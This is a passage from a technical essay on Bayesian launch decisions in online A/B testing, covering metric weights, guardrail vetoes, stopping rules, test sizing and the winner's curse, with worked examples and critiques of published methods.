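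E2 involved two metrics, M1 and M3. M3 measures customer experience, and its value was unknown. Ng and Imbens calculate the expected loss for a range of trade-offs and conclude that Amazon should launch if it is willing to invest 100 or more in M1 for each unit gained in M3. They vary both the value of M3 and the willingness to invest in M1, but with two metrics and equal costs, only the ratio of the weights affects the decision, so a single break-even number would be enough. In the running example, that number is 2.2, so the stakeholders only have to agree on whether a point of retention is worth more or less than 2.2 points of purchases.

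The weights represent how much the company values one metric compared with another, not how much it dislikes uncertainty, so Ng and Imbens's description of these variations as changes in "risk appetite" is misleading. As with a single metric, the spread of the posterior doesn't affect the decision when the loss is linear.

### When correlation between metrics matters

With a linear loss, the company needs only the posterior mean of the effect on each metric, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the effects are correlated. But correlation can change the posterior means, since under a joint prior a bad result on retention can lower the estimated gain in purchases.

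Suppose the estimate for retention is −0.16 with a standard error of 0.10, and past effects on retention have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. Assume also that the sampling errors are independent and that a point of retention is worth one point of purchases. The next table shows how the posterior means depend on the correlation between true effects in the joint prior.

| Prior correlation | Posterior mean, purchases | Posterior mean, retention | Weighted sum | Decision |
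|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.254 | −0.094 | 0.160 | Launch |
| 0 | 0.173 | −0.080 | 0.093 | Launch |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | −0.058 | −0.009 | Roll back |

Sampling errors are often correlated because the same users generate both metrics, and this correlation also affects the posterior means. In Ng and Imbens's recommended priors, the correlations between true effects are so close to zero that they would hardly affect any decision.

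Correlation also matters when the loss depends non-linearly on the combined effect. For example, two equally valuable metrics might each have a posterior mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so their combined effect has a mean of 0.20. If their posterior correlation is 0.8, losses on the two metrics tend to occur together, and the expected harm is 0.141. The expected harm falls to 0.014 if the correlation is −0.8, because a loss on one metric usually comes with a gain on the other. A company that weighs combined harm five times as heavily as gain should launch in the second case but not in the first.

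Correlation also affects what Ng and Imbens call the joint probability of success, such as the probability that revenue and customer experience both improve. This probability may interest stakeholders, but it is a poor launch criterion because it doesn't measure how large the improvements are.

### A large weight is not a veto

A guardrail metric is one that a launch should not harm. Ng and Imbens suggest inflating the metric's weight, but when the loss is linear, a large enough gain in another metric can outweigh the harm at any finite weight. For example, if a point of retention is worth ten points of purchases, a change that lowers retention by 0.08 passes only if it raises purchases by more than 0.80.

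A weight of 100 would block nearly every change that appears to harm retention, since few changes raise purchases by 8%. But purchases would then have almost no influence on the decision. With the priors and standard errors above and no correlation, the decision would match the sign of retention's posterior mean in about 99% of experiments. The company would therefore launch about half of all changes, and the launched changes would lower purchases by about 0.10 on average.

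Assigning an infinite loss to any real harm to retention would block every launch, because a normal posterior always leaves some probability of harm, which makes the expected loss of launching infinite. A workable veto therefore has to apply not to the real effect but to something the company can calculate, such as the estimated effect, the probability of harm beyond a margin, or the expected harm.

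### Vetoes and worst-metric rules

Spotify lets a single metric veto a launch. Under the basic rule of Schultzberg and colleagues, repeated in their updated 2026 summary, a change launches only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. The full version also requires that no metric is significantly worse and that the experiment passes quality checks, such as one for uneven traffic between the groups.

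Success metrics and guardrails need different corrections. With five success metrics, a change with no effect has five chances to appear successful by luck, so the significance threshold for each has to fall from 0.05 to 0.01. Guardrails don't need a lower threshold, because a change has to pass all of them, but each added guardrail gives a good change another chance to fail. If each of ten independent guardrail tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all ten pass is only 11%.

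Schultzberg and colleagues therefore design each test for higher power. They simulated a good change with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks, all independent. Under the full rule, the change was launched in 26% of simulations without corrections and in 86% with them. The correction raises the power of each guardrail test from 80% to about 97%, which requires roughly twice as many users if the margin stays the same.

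A veto is easier to agree on because it requires a margin for each guardrail but no exchange rate between metrics. However, it can lead to decisions that no sensible weights would justify. Suppose each guardrail has a margin of 0.5 and the estimates are very precise. Change A raises purchases by 2.0 and lowers one guardrail by 0.6. Change B raises purchases by 0.1 and lowers ten guardrails by 0.4 each. The basic rule rejects A and launches B. If every guardrail has the same weight, rejecting A makes sense only if that weight is above 3.3, and launching B only if it is below 0.025. Spotify's full rule would reject B too, because the declines are significant, but it would still reject A however much purchases rose.

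Alcain and colleagues propose two policies for extending Expected Bayesian Loss, the average harm from a launch, to several metrics. Their "min-max" policy, which they recommend for non-negotiable metrics such as server error rates, bases the launch decision on the worst metric. If all metrics share one threshold, the policy still sets an exchange rate between them, because it treats a 1% rise in errors as equal to a 1% fall in revenue. Separate thresholds avoid this. The policy also becomes stricter with every metric added. If each of ten independent metrics has a 20% chance of blocking a harmless change, the rate Meta's thresholds imply for one metric, together they would block 89% of harmless changes.

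The other policy takes a weighted sum of the expected harms. It needs explicit weights, as Alcain and colleagues stress, but small harms to many metrics now add up. It still doesn't count gains, so a large improvement in one metric can't offset a small decline in another. It also ignores correlation between metrics, because it averages the harm to each one separately. In the earlier example with two equally valuable metrics, the weighted sum is 0.153 whether the metrics tend to decline together or to offset each other.

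Weights and vetoes can also work together. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose, code and test changes to a recommendation service. The system combines several business objectives into one "exchange score", so a decline in a single guardrail doesn't automatically block a launch. A severe decline still does, while a moderate one is referred to people, who can approve the change if the gain is large enough. *AgentX* argues that this makes noise less likely to block good changes. The approach is sensible because weights can handle ordinary trade-offs, and the company can keep vetoes for the few harms that no realistic gain would justify, such as a breach of contract.

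### Where the weights come from

Ng and Imbens discuss three sources of weights, the simplest of which is managers' judgement. A business leader might decide that a dollar of revenue is worth 100 dollars of investment in North America, and the company would then apply that rate to every policy there. This is quick and makes the values explicit, but a business's leaders usually disagree. Calculating the break-even weight first shows whether the disagreement matters. If one manager in the running example thinks a point of retention is worth 0.5 points of purchases and another thinks it is worth 2, both should want to launch.

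A second approach is to infer the weights from past decisions. Suppose the company launched a change that raised purchases by 0.30 and lowered retention by 0.10. That makes sense only if a point of retention is worth less than 3 points of purchases. If the company also rolled back a change that raised purchases by 0.20 and lowered retention by 0.10, a point of retention must be worth more than 2 points of purchases. Together, the two decisions imply a weight between 2 and 3.

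One more launch, with effects of 0.10 and −0.10, would require a weight below 1, and no weight would then fit all three decisions. Ng and Imbens acknowledge that this can happen, and it almost certainly would across 1,000 decisions by different managers. A statistical model that allows for occasional mistakes could still find the weight that best fits the past decisions. But that weight would also reflect any consistent bias in them, so the company would repeat old errors with more confidence.

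The third source is a predictive model, such as one that estimates how much revenue faster delivery will generate. Ng and Imbens consider this more objective but warn that companies often can't check the model's accuracy. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the uncertainty can be. It uses records of customer behaviour instead of experiments to estimate how much more Amazon customers spend after taking certain actions, such as joining a programme. The method predicts both spending and the action from other information about the customer, then measures how the unexplained parts of the two vary together.

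For one action, the new method gave a value of 19, with an interval from −2 to 36, while Amazon's older method gave 8. For another, the new method gave 299 and the older one 384. More and colleagues report that the methods agreed for 86% of more than 100 actions, but both could be wrong in the same way, since both depend on the assumption that the recorded information captures every relevant difference between customers. The estimates also describe customers who chose the action themselves, and customers who join a programme only because a new button prompted them may be worth less.

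A company can still make a decision when it is uncertain about a weight. If the errors in the weight and in the estimated effect are independent, the expected value of a metric's change is the average weight times the posterior mean. A company that thinks a point of retention is worth anywhere from 0 to 3 points of purchases, with an average of 1.5, should launch the change in the running example. But errors in a weight don't cancel out over many experiments the way sampling errors do, because a weight that is too low undervalues the metric in every decision.

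Some weights estimated from past experiments are meant to predict a goal that is slow or noisy to measure. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) combines several quick metrics into one that stands in for such a goal. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) does this at Netflix and includes the goal itself in the blend. In one example, the best blend puts all the weight on clicks when each group has fewer than about two million users, and gives plays a growing weight in larger tests. The weights change because plays are noisy and become better predictors with more data. Weights that express a preference shouldn't change this way, since what a play is worth to Netflix doesn't depend on the size of a test.

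A joint prior lets the result for clicks inform the posterior for plays, so the trade-off weights need to reflect only what the company values. If clicks matter only as a sign of future plays, their weight should be zero, because otherwise the same evidence would count twice.

### Weights chosen after the results

Stakeholders often settle on weights only after they see which metrics went up and which went down. A similar habit invalidates the reported error rate in conventional testing. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an epidemiologist who picks her significance level after the trial, claiming 0.01 if p is 0.01 and 0.05 if p is 0.05. If she would have accepted a level as high as 0.10, her actual false positive rate is 0.10, whichever level she reports.

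Bayesian decisions don't have this problem, in a specific sense. Let $B$ be any rule that picks a loss function after seeing the data $x$. Chugg and colleagues prove that the action

$$a^*(x)=\arg\min_a\int L_{B(x)}(a,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

has the lowest possible Bayes risk when that risk is also measured with the chosen loss, $L_{B(x)}$. The proof is the same as for a fixed loss, because the loss function is known once the data are in. Chugg and colleagues note that the result isn't new, and that its price is the loss of any false positive guarantee that holds without a prior.

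Changing the weights on metrics during an experiment is useful when circumstances really change. If warehouse space becomes scarce, for example, the company can raise the weight on inventory and recalculate the decision from the same posterior, without new data or a statistical penalty.

But the theorem assumes that the chosen loss is the right one. Suppose a point of retention is worth 3 points of purchases to the company. The change in the running example then has a value of −0.067, and the company should roll it back. Someone who wants to launch could see the results, argue for a weight of 1, and report a value of +0.093. That weight makes launching optimal, but the company would still lose 0.067 if it launched.

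An advocate who can choose any positive weights can justify a launch unless every metric looks worse. The resulting loss depends on the number of metrics. The table covers the case where the metrics are equally valuable, their posterior means are independent and normally distributed around zero across experiments, and there is no launch cost.

| Number of metrics | Launches with the right weights | Launches with convenient weights | Share of the possible gain that remains |
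|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 71% |
| 5 | 50% | 97% | 14% |

Significance tests allow something similar to choosing convenient weights. Schultzberg and Frånberg say that most platforms launch a change if any metric crosses the significance threshold, so each added metric raises the false positive rate. In simulations by Schultzberg and colleagues, a change with no effect on five independent success metrics showed a significant gain on at least one of them 23% of the time. Dividing the threshold by the number of metrics corrects for this. No such correction exists for convenient weights, because the weights can be wrong even when the posterior is accurate.

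The way companies reward teams gives them a reason to choose metric weights that favor launching. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, models a firm in which product teams earn credit for the measured effects of their launches, while the owner of the customer experience cares about the true effects. *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (2026) proves that judging launches on a separate sample of users aligns the two sides' incentives when teams are rewarded for measured effects. A separate sample would remove gains that came from luck, but it would not stop teams from choosing convenient weights. If a change truly raises purchases and harms retention, the second sample will also favor launching when retention is given too little weight.

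It is a better protection to have someone other than the change's advocates set the weights before the experiment. Kessler describes this arrangement at Amazon, where the owner of one customer experience sets launch criteria for a primary metric and a protected secondary one. Since September 2024, the testing software has prevented teams from launching features that don't meet the criteria. An owner who later has good reason to change a weight can apply the new value to every pending experiment, which makes it harder to favour a single launch.

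## When to stop collecting data and decide

A company that is unsure whether to launch can also keep the experiment running. More data may prevent a mistake, but while the test lasts, some users get the worse version. Expected loss helps with this choice because it puts the value of more data and the value of the launch in the same units.

### What another sample is worth

In the running example, learning the true lift before deciding would be worth 0.057 to the company. This value of perfect information equals the smaller of the two expected opportunity losses.

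Real data are worth less than that. Let $\sigma_2$ be the standard error of a further sample on its own, and $\tau_2$ the posterior standard deviation once the company has added it. The posterior mean may then move up or down. Seen from today, its expected value is still $m_1$, and its standard deviation $q$ follows from

$$\frac{1}{\tau_2^2}=\frac{1}{\tau_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2},\qquad q^2=\tau_1^2-\tau_2^2$$

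The more uncertainty the sample removes, the further the mean is likely to move. If $m_1$ is positive, the sample is useful only when it pushes the mean below zero, because the company then avoids a launch it would otherwise have made. The average saving is the opportunity-loss formula with $q$ in place of $\tau_1$:

$$\text{value of the sample}=q\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m_1}{q}\right)-m_1\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_1}{q}\right)$$

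For a second sample as large as the first, $q$ is 0.165. The sample has a 15% chance of reversing the decision and is worth 0.0126 points of lift per later user, which is 22% of the value of perfect information.

Waiting has a price. If the company launches now, all users get the change. If it extends the test, half of them stay in the control group and miss an average lift of 0.173. Let $D$ be the length of the extension and $T$ the time from now until the change stops mattering, for instance because a redesign replaces it. Extending the test is better than launching now if

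$$0.0126\,(T-D)>\frac{0.173}{2}\,D$$

which means that $T$ must be more than about 7.9 times $D$. Two more weeks of testing make sense only if the change will matter for at least 16 weeks. A different length doesn't help much. With an extension half or twice as long as the original test, the horizon would have to exceed about 9.3 or 9.4 times the length of the original test. Releasing the change gradually while measuring it would alter the calculation, since fewer users would have to wait.

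With a launch cost of 0.20, the expected losses of launching and rolling back are closer together, and the second sample is worth 0.053 per later user, four times as much as without the cost.

A team that judged an extension one day at a time would stop too early. If the second sample takes 14 days, the first day alone is worth about 0.000005, less than a two-thousandth of the value of all 14, because one day of data would almost never reverse the decision.

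### Choosing the size in advance

Many companies have to fix the length of a test before it starts. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2019) works out the most profitable test size for a company with a fixed number of customers, $N$. The company tests two versions on $n$ customers each, then gives the version that performed better to the remaining $N-2n$. A larger test makes the choice more reliable but leaves fewer customers to benefit from it.

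In their model, the profit from a customer has standard deviation $s$, and each version's true average comes from the same normal prior, with standard deviation $\omega$. Compared with picking a version at random, the test raises the expected total profit by

$$(N-2n)\,\frac{\omega^2}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\sqrt{\omega^2+s^2/n}}$$

The fraction is the average gain per remaining customer. Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives $4\omega^2n^2+6s^2n=s^2N$, and the positive solution is

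$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{N}{4}\left(\frac{s}{\omega}\right)^2+\left(\frac34\left(\frac{s}{\omega}\right)^2\right)^2}-\frac34\left(\frac{s}{\omega}\right)^2$$

When the number of customers $N$ is large, quadrupling it roughly doubles the best test size $n^*$. A standard sample-size formula ignores $N$, so it can give a test size larger than the company's customer base. The test size from the formula also grows with the variance $s^2$, whereas $n^*$ grows no faster than the standard deviation $s$.

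Feit and Berman estimated the prior for a website from 2,101 earlier tests. The average click rate was 68%, and the prior standard deviation for each version was 3 percentage points. Two versions therefore differ by 3.4 points on average (the paper gives 2.3 because of an error in a formula). The table shows their results for 100,000 visitors. The standard test has 80% power to detect a 2% lift at the 0.05 level.

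| Plan | Visitors per group | Wrong version deployed | Expected clicks | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, random choice | none | 50% | 68,000 | 0% |
| Standard test | 18,468 | 3.6% | 69,060 | 63% |
| Test and roll | 2,284 | 10.0% | 69,536 | 91% |
| Thompson sampling | varies | not applicable | 69,672 | 99% |
| Perfect information | none | 0% | 69,693 | 100% |

The smaller test leads to the wrong version being deployed almost three times as often as the standard test, but it results in 476 more clicks. Most of its errors involve versions that hardly differ, while the standard test exposes more than 18,000 visitors to the worse version. Feit and Berman assume that the version with the better results is deployed after either test, even if the difference isn't significant, so the standard test's disadvantage here comes entirely from its size.

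The reported regret for the small test is 0.22% of the clicks the company would get with perfect information. This percentage is small partly because that total includes 68,000 clicks that would happen without any test. The small test loses 9% of what the company could have gained. Thompson sampling, which keeps shifting visitors towards the version that is doing better, loses only 1%, but it needs software that can change the allocation continuously.

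The eightfold difference in size depends on the prior. Suppose the company in the running example has 100 million customers, 5% of whom buy. If we ignore the slightly negative prior mean, the formula recommends 6.1 million customers per group. A standard test for a lift of 0.5% needs 11.9 million per group, only about twice as many. If the company has 13 million customers, the formula recommends 1.52 million per group, the size of the test in the example. The standard test would then need more customers than the company has.

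Feit and Berman's advertising example is less convincing. For a million customers, they recommend 11,391 people per group, compared with 4.8 million for a standard test. But their prior comes from the average sales in the control groups of five campaigns, which had a standard deviation of $4.40 per customer. They treat the averages with and without advertising as two independent draws from that prior. This implies that advertising raises or lowers profit by about $5 per customer on average, when average sales are about $10. Differences between campaigns are weak evidence of how much advertising changes profit within one. If the true effect had a standard deviation of $0.50, the formula would give about 96,000 people per group.

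The model also leaves out launch costs and assumes the same prior for both versions. Feit and Berman show that the new version should get the larger group if the company knows less about it than about the existing one.

### Stopping when the expected loss is small

A team that can look at its results during the test doesn't have to commit to a size. Chris Stucchio proposed a stopping rule in blog posts in 2014 and in a 2015 white paper for the testing platform VWO. The team picks a "threshold of caring", a difference so small that it wouldn't mind choosing the wrong version. It then updates the posterior as data arrive, and stops when the expected opportunity loss of the better-looking version falls below that threshold. With $\varepsilon$ for the threshold, or tolerance, the rule is to stop when

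$$\min\big(E[\max(0,\theta)\mid x],\;E[\max(0,-\theta)\mid x]\big)<\varepsilon$$

and to choose the action with the smaller loss. Stucchio applied it to conversion rates and found an exact formula for the loss, which saves the platform from calculating an integral numerically each time.

In the running example, the smaller expected loss is 0.057. A team would stop and launch with a tolerance of 0.10 but keep collecting data with a tolerance of 0.05. The rule always stops the test eventually. Even if the posterior mean stays at zero, the loss falls below 0.05 once the test has about 14 times as many users as the example.

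Since the smaller expected loss is the value of perfect information, the rule continues the test as long as knowing the true effect would be worth more than $\varepsilon$. But more data would provide only part of that information, and the rule doesn't account for how much the next sample would reveal, what it would cost or how long the company would use the result. With a tolerance of 0.05, the company in the example would keep testing even if a redesign were due in a month. A sensible tolerance is therefore higher for short-lived changes and expensive tests. Hayden and Armitage's team at Autotrader varies its thresholds with the stakes, using strict ones for the company's main metrics and major site changes, and looser ones for small changes that tidy up the code or the branding.

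The main testing platforms no longer rely on this rule alone. According to Wingify's *What is a Smart Decision*, a help page for VWO, the older version of the software recommends a variation only if its potential loss is below the threshold of caring and its probability of beating the baseline is at least 95%. VWO sets the threshold at 0.75% of the current conversion rate, or 0.1% for revenue goals. With a flat prior, a variation that meets the 95% condition has an expected loss of at most 0.021 standard errors, which could exceed the 0.75% threshold only if the standard error were above 36 points of lift. In practice, the 95% condition therefore determines nearly all the decisions. New campaigns use a different engine, which VWO says corrects automatically for repeated checks and multiple comparisons.

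LaunchDarkly, another platform, shows the expected loss but doesn't use it to pick a winner. Its *Bayesian experiment results* defines the winner as the variation most likely to be best among those with a high probability of beating the control. GrowthBook introduced the same measure as "risk" and suggested stopping a test when the risk falls below the team's tolerance. According to a reply in GrowthBook's user forum, the figure now appears in a tooltip, separate from the chance to win.

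Expected loss already includes the probability that the variation is worse, but several of these sources describe it as the average loss if the variation is worse. LaunchDarkly gives the example of a variation with a 96% chance of beating the control and an expected loss of 0.5%, and says that conversion would fall by 0.5% on average if the variation turned out to be worse. The average fall in that case would be 0.5% divided by 0.04, or 12.5%. GrowthBook makes the same mistake, as do Hayden and Armitage. A manager who believed them would set the tolerance for expected loss far too high.

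### The effect of repeated checks

Checking an ordinary test every day and stopping at the first significant result produces many false positives. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated repeated checking with Bayesian rules, using outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and a true effect of either zero or 0.20. The analyst checked the results after every 50 users per group, up to 5,000. The first two rules in the table use a flat prior.

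| Stop when | False positive rate | Correct choice if effect is 0.20 | Average users per group if effect is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being better exceeds 95% | 0.303 | 100% | 185 |
| Expected loss is below 0.02 | 0.499 | 95% | 85 |
| Bayes factor exceeds 20 | 0.019 | 100% | 502 |

The false positive rate is 0.303, rather than the 0.05 a single check would give, because each further check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. With a flat prior, the 95% rule is the same as stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, so using this Bayesian rule does not prevent the extra false positives.

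The false positive rate of 0.499 has a different cause. The expected-loss rule must choose one of the versions when it stops. In this simulation it always stops by 800 users per group, because the posterior is then so narrow that either choice has a small expected loss. If the versions are equally good, the new one is ahead half the time. Looking at the data only once, at a fixed sample size, and launching whenever the estimate is positive would also give a false positive rate of 50%.

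Stucchio's rule limits the expected loss rather than the number of false positives, so it is fairer to judge the rule by loss. In theory, checking the results repeatedly does not break this limit. If the prior is correct, the posterior is correct at every check, regardless of why the team stops. The rule ends a test only when the expected loss is below $\varepsilon$, so the average over all stopped tests is also below $\varepsilon$.

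In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) simulated tests that compared one version's unknown conversion rate with a fixed rate of 50%. They drew 5,000 true rates, mostly between 44% and 56%, and looked at each test up to 1,000 times. The average realised loss equalled the tolerance when the analyst's prior matched the distribution of the true rates, but exceeded it when the prior was flat.

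In the running example, the expected loss of launching is 0.028 with a flat prior, half the 0.057 that the correct prior gives. A team with a tolerance of 0.05 would stop and launch, believing it was well within its limit. Early in a test the estimates are noisy and the prior matters most, so a rule that stops early is especially vulnerable to a wrong prior. A prior built from an archive of winning experiments would cause the same problem.

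Maharaj and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulated tests of identical versions and found that the expected-loss rule didn't control false positives. But they counted any decision to stop as a false positive, including a decision to keep the control. By that measure, a rule that always stops eventually would fail to control false positives even if it never launched anything.

Adobe chose a method whose confidence intervals remain valid no matter how often experimenters check the results. In 2,089 experiments on its platform, an ordinary test found 901 significant results, of which 308 were not significant under the new method. Some of those 308 were probably real effects, because the new method needs two to three times as many users to reach the same power.

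### Bayes factors and the cost of shipping

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. For a test of whether a change has any effect, it is

$$BF=\frac{p(x\mid\text{some effect})}{p(x\mid\text{no effect})}$$

The numerator of the Bayes factor averages over possible effect sizes, so the analyst has to supply a prior for them, and it can't be flat. If the possible effects in the running example have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.40, the Bayes factor is 1.03, so the data are almost equally probable with or without an effect. A free launch is still worthwhile, because a change with no effect would cause no loss.

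A team that stops only when the Bayes factor exceeds 20 has a false positive rate of at most 5%, no matter how often it looks. If the change has no effect, the factor behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair games. At any time, the gambler has no more than a dollar on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The rate in the simulation was lower still, partly because half of the false alarms favour the control.

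That protection requires a larger observed lift before launch. With the standard error in the running example, the Bayes factor reaches 20 only at an observed lift of 2.04. The usual significance rule requires 0.82, and the expected-loss rule without a launch cost requires 0.156.

Schultzberg and Frånberg then compared the rules by regret, the measure that expected-loss stopping is meant to reduce. In this simulation, 70% of changes had no effect, and the effects of the others had a standard deviation of 0.20. Each test had at most 1,000 users per group. A wrong choice added the size of the true effect to the regret, and every launch added a shipping cost. When the shipping cost was zero, the expected-loss rule had the lowest regret. But it shipped half of all changes, while a rule that required a Bayes factor above 2 shipped 18%. The Bayes-factor rule's regret became the lower of the two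 at a shipping cost of about 0.003, which is 2% of the average size of a real effect.

Schultzberg and Frånberg attribute the expected-loss rule's success with free shipping partly to its speed. But their measure of regret doesn't penalize longer tests or tests with more users, so speed can't have helped directly. If anything, the comparison leaves out the main advantage of stopping early.

The more important problem is that the expected-loss rule left out the shipping cost, which the simulation subtracted after each launch. The next table gives the average net gain per experiment, in thousandths of the metric's unit, for the same mix of effects and a fixed 1,000 users per group. It adds a rule that includes the cost and uses the correct prior.

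| Shipping cost | Launch if estimate is positive | Launch if positive and Bayes factor exceeds 2 | Launch if posterior mean exceeds the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 23.4 |
| 0.003 | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| 0.010 | 18.4 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| 0.050 | −1.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 |

The Bayes factor again does better than the rule that ignores the cost of shipping once that cost is high enough, but here the crossover is at about 0.006 because the sample size is fixed. It never does better than the rule that includes the cost. At a cost of 0.05 the Bayes factor and the rule that includes the cost are nearly equal, because at this sample size a Bayes factor of 2 happens to require almost the same estimate as that rule.

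Including the shipping cost in the loss also removes most of the false positives. At shipping costs of 0, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.05, the rule in the last column launches 50%, 25%, 9% and 1% of the changes that have no effect. The simulation is therefore a good argument against using Stucchio's loss function when launches have costs, but not against deciding by expected loss.

A team can easily correct Stucchio's rule by subtracting the launch cost from $\theta$ before calculating either loss. In the running example, a cost of 0.20 raises the smaller loss from 0.057 to 0.112. A team with a tolerance of 0.10 would then keep testing instead of launching. Schultzberg and Frånberg are right that this cost is seldom zero, particularly for new features and anything that competes for space in an app.

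### Charging for each week of the test

A company can include the cost of testing in the loss instead of choosing a tolerance. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe such a system at Amazon in *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning*. At the end of each week, the system chooses whether to continue the test, stop and launch, or stop without launching. Each further week has a fixed cost, which includes the delay to other teams that need the same part of the site. The system also counts the change's effect on customers in the treatment group during the test. The value of a launch is its effect on all customers over the following year, minus a one-off launch cost.

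Wan and colleagues show what one more week is worth when launching is free. Let $N$ be the number of customers, $R$ the number of weeks for which a change launched today would count, and $n_T$ the number of customers in the treatment group. The posterior mean effect per customer per week is $m$ today and will be $m'$ next week, and a week of testing costs $k$. Compared with deciding now, deciding next week gains

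$$NR\big(E[\max(0,m')]-\max(0,m)\big)-N\,E[\max(0,m')]+n_T\,m-k$$

The part with $R$ is the value of the new information, which is never negative. To get it, the company pays for another week of testing and loses a week of benefit from a possible launch, except in the treatment group, which already has the change. Comparing the value of the information with these losses gave the ratio of 7.9 in the running example, with $k=0$ and half of the customers in treatment.

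The formula accounts for only the next week, but a short extension may be worthless even when a longer one is not. Wan and colleagues therefore train a neural network on simulated experiments to estimate the total future value of each action. Its inputs include features of the experiment, such as the prior and expected traffic, so one network can be used for many experiments.

They tested it on simulations based on two years of Amazon experiments, with a maximum length of four weeks. Amazon keeps the unit of value secret.

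| Rule | Average weeks | Cost of testing | Gain from launches | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance test at four weeks | 4.0 | 2.63 | 4.31 | 1.68 |
| Positive expected gain at four weeks | 4.0 | 2.63 | 6.35 | 3.72 |
| Stop at a Bayes factor of 3 | 1.7 | 0.69 | 4.40 | 3.91 |
| Wan and colleagues' rule | 2.3 | 0.53 | 5.18 | 4.64 |

The total also includes small effects on customers during the test, although the printed components for the Bayes-factor rule add up to only 3.75. Most of the improvement over the significance test comes from changing the launch decision. Launching whenever the expected gain is positive, without changing the test's length, raises the value from 1.68 to 3.72, and stopping early adds another 0.92. Wan and colleagues' rule runs longer on average than the Bayes-factor rule, but testing costs less under it, presumably because it ends the expensive experiments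 first.

The simulation by Wan and colleagues gives their own rule an advantage. They drew the true effects from posteriors calculated with the same kind of prior that the network uses, so the prior was right by construction. They also judged every method by their own measure of value, which the Bayes-factor and significance rules aren't designed to maximise. The ranking is believable, but the size of the rule's advantage could be quite different in real experiments. Wan and colleagues call for a study of what happens when the prior is wrong.

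Schultzberg and Frånberg argue that rules based on costs and rules based on Bayes factors are often the same thing. Their proof covers the case where the effect is either zero or one known size. Let $\pi$ be the posterior probability that there is an effect, $K_1$ the cost of a false launch, $K_2$ the cost of a missed one and $k$ the cost of another observation. The lowest expected cost from stage $n$ onwards is

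$$V_n(\pi)=\min\big\{K_2\,\pi,\;\;K_1(1-\pi),\;\;k+E[V_{n+1}(\pi')\mid\pi]\big\}$$

where the three terms are the costs of rolling back, launching and continuing. The first two are straight lines in $\pi$, and the lowest cost over all policies is a concave curve beneath them. Continuing is therefore best only in a middle range of $\pi$. Since $\pi$ rises with the Bayes factor, the best policy is to launch above one value of the factor and roll back below another. With a continuous range of possible effects, the result holds only approximately, and Schultzberg and Frånberg haven't measured the gap when the two kinds of mistake have different costs.

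They correctly conclude that a company sets its error rates when it chooses its costs, but those error rates may offer no protection. When they applied their method to Wan and colleagues' measure of value, with a launch cost of 50 and a benefit lasting a year, the best policy was to launch once the Bayes factor exceeded about 0.42, a level at which the data slightly favour no effect. The upper bound on the probability of a false positive is one divided by the threshold. Here that is about 2.4, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

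## What the rule earns across many experiments

The outcome of one launch is poor evidence about a launch rule, because chance can lead a good rule to launch a harmful change or a bad rule to launch a helpful one. A fairer test is the total true lift, minus launch costs, that the rule produces across an experimentation programme. Unlike a count of errors, this total gives more weight to larger mistakes. But the company never observes the true lifts, and the obvious way to estimate their total is badly biased.

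### The winner's curse

Adding up the observed lifts of all the launched changes overestimates their total effect, because a company is more likely to launch a change when chance has inflated its estimate. The table shows the average result of 100 experiments with the running example's prior and standard error, if launches are free.

| Rule | Launches | Sum of observed lifts | Sum of true lifts |
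|---|---|---|---|
| Launch if p < 0.05 | 7 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Launch if posterior mean is positive | 34 | 20.1 | 5.8 |
| Launch if observed lift is positive | 44 | 20.9 | 5.5 |

The observed total is three to four times the true total. Ranking the rules by it also wrongly puts the third ahead of the second. That will happen with any data, because no rule can have a higher sum of observed lifts than one that launches every change with a positive estimate. Running more experiments doesn't help, since the overstatement grows in proportion to their number. Only more users per experiment would reduce it.

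One remedy is to add up the posterior means of the launched changes instead, as Kessler does for features launched at Amazon. If the prior is right, this gives the correct total on average. Schultzberg and Frånberg warn that the prior can go out of date as a programme runs out of easy improvements. Suppose the average true lift in the example has fallen from −0.10 to −0.20, but the company still uses the old prior. Its posterior means would add up to 4.5 per 100 experiments, while the true total would be 2.8. This error is serious, but much smaller than that of the raw sum, which would be 16.1.

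*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two situations in which the winner's curse arises. In one, a company tests challengers against an already optimised default, so most challengers probably have no effect. In the other, it tests many interventions at once and picks the one with the highest estimate. If 20 useless interventions have independent estimates with a standard error of 0.50, the highest estimate will show a gain of 0.93 on average. When the estimates are equally precise and share one prior, shrinkage changes how much the company should expect from the top intervention, but not which intervention ranks first. When the company tests a challenger, shrinkage can change the decision, because the company can keep the default.

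### eBay's experiments in 2016

Goldberg and Johndrow estimated a prior from the A/B tests that eBay ran in 2016. They modelled the true lifts, in percent, as a t-distribution with 2.31 degrees of freedom, a location of −0.02 and a scale of 0.18. With so few degrees of freedom, the tails are very heavy. Nearly 3% of changes have a true lift more than 0.90 away from the centre, compared with fewer than one in a million under a normal distribution with the same scale.

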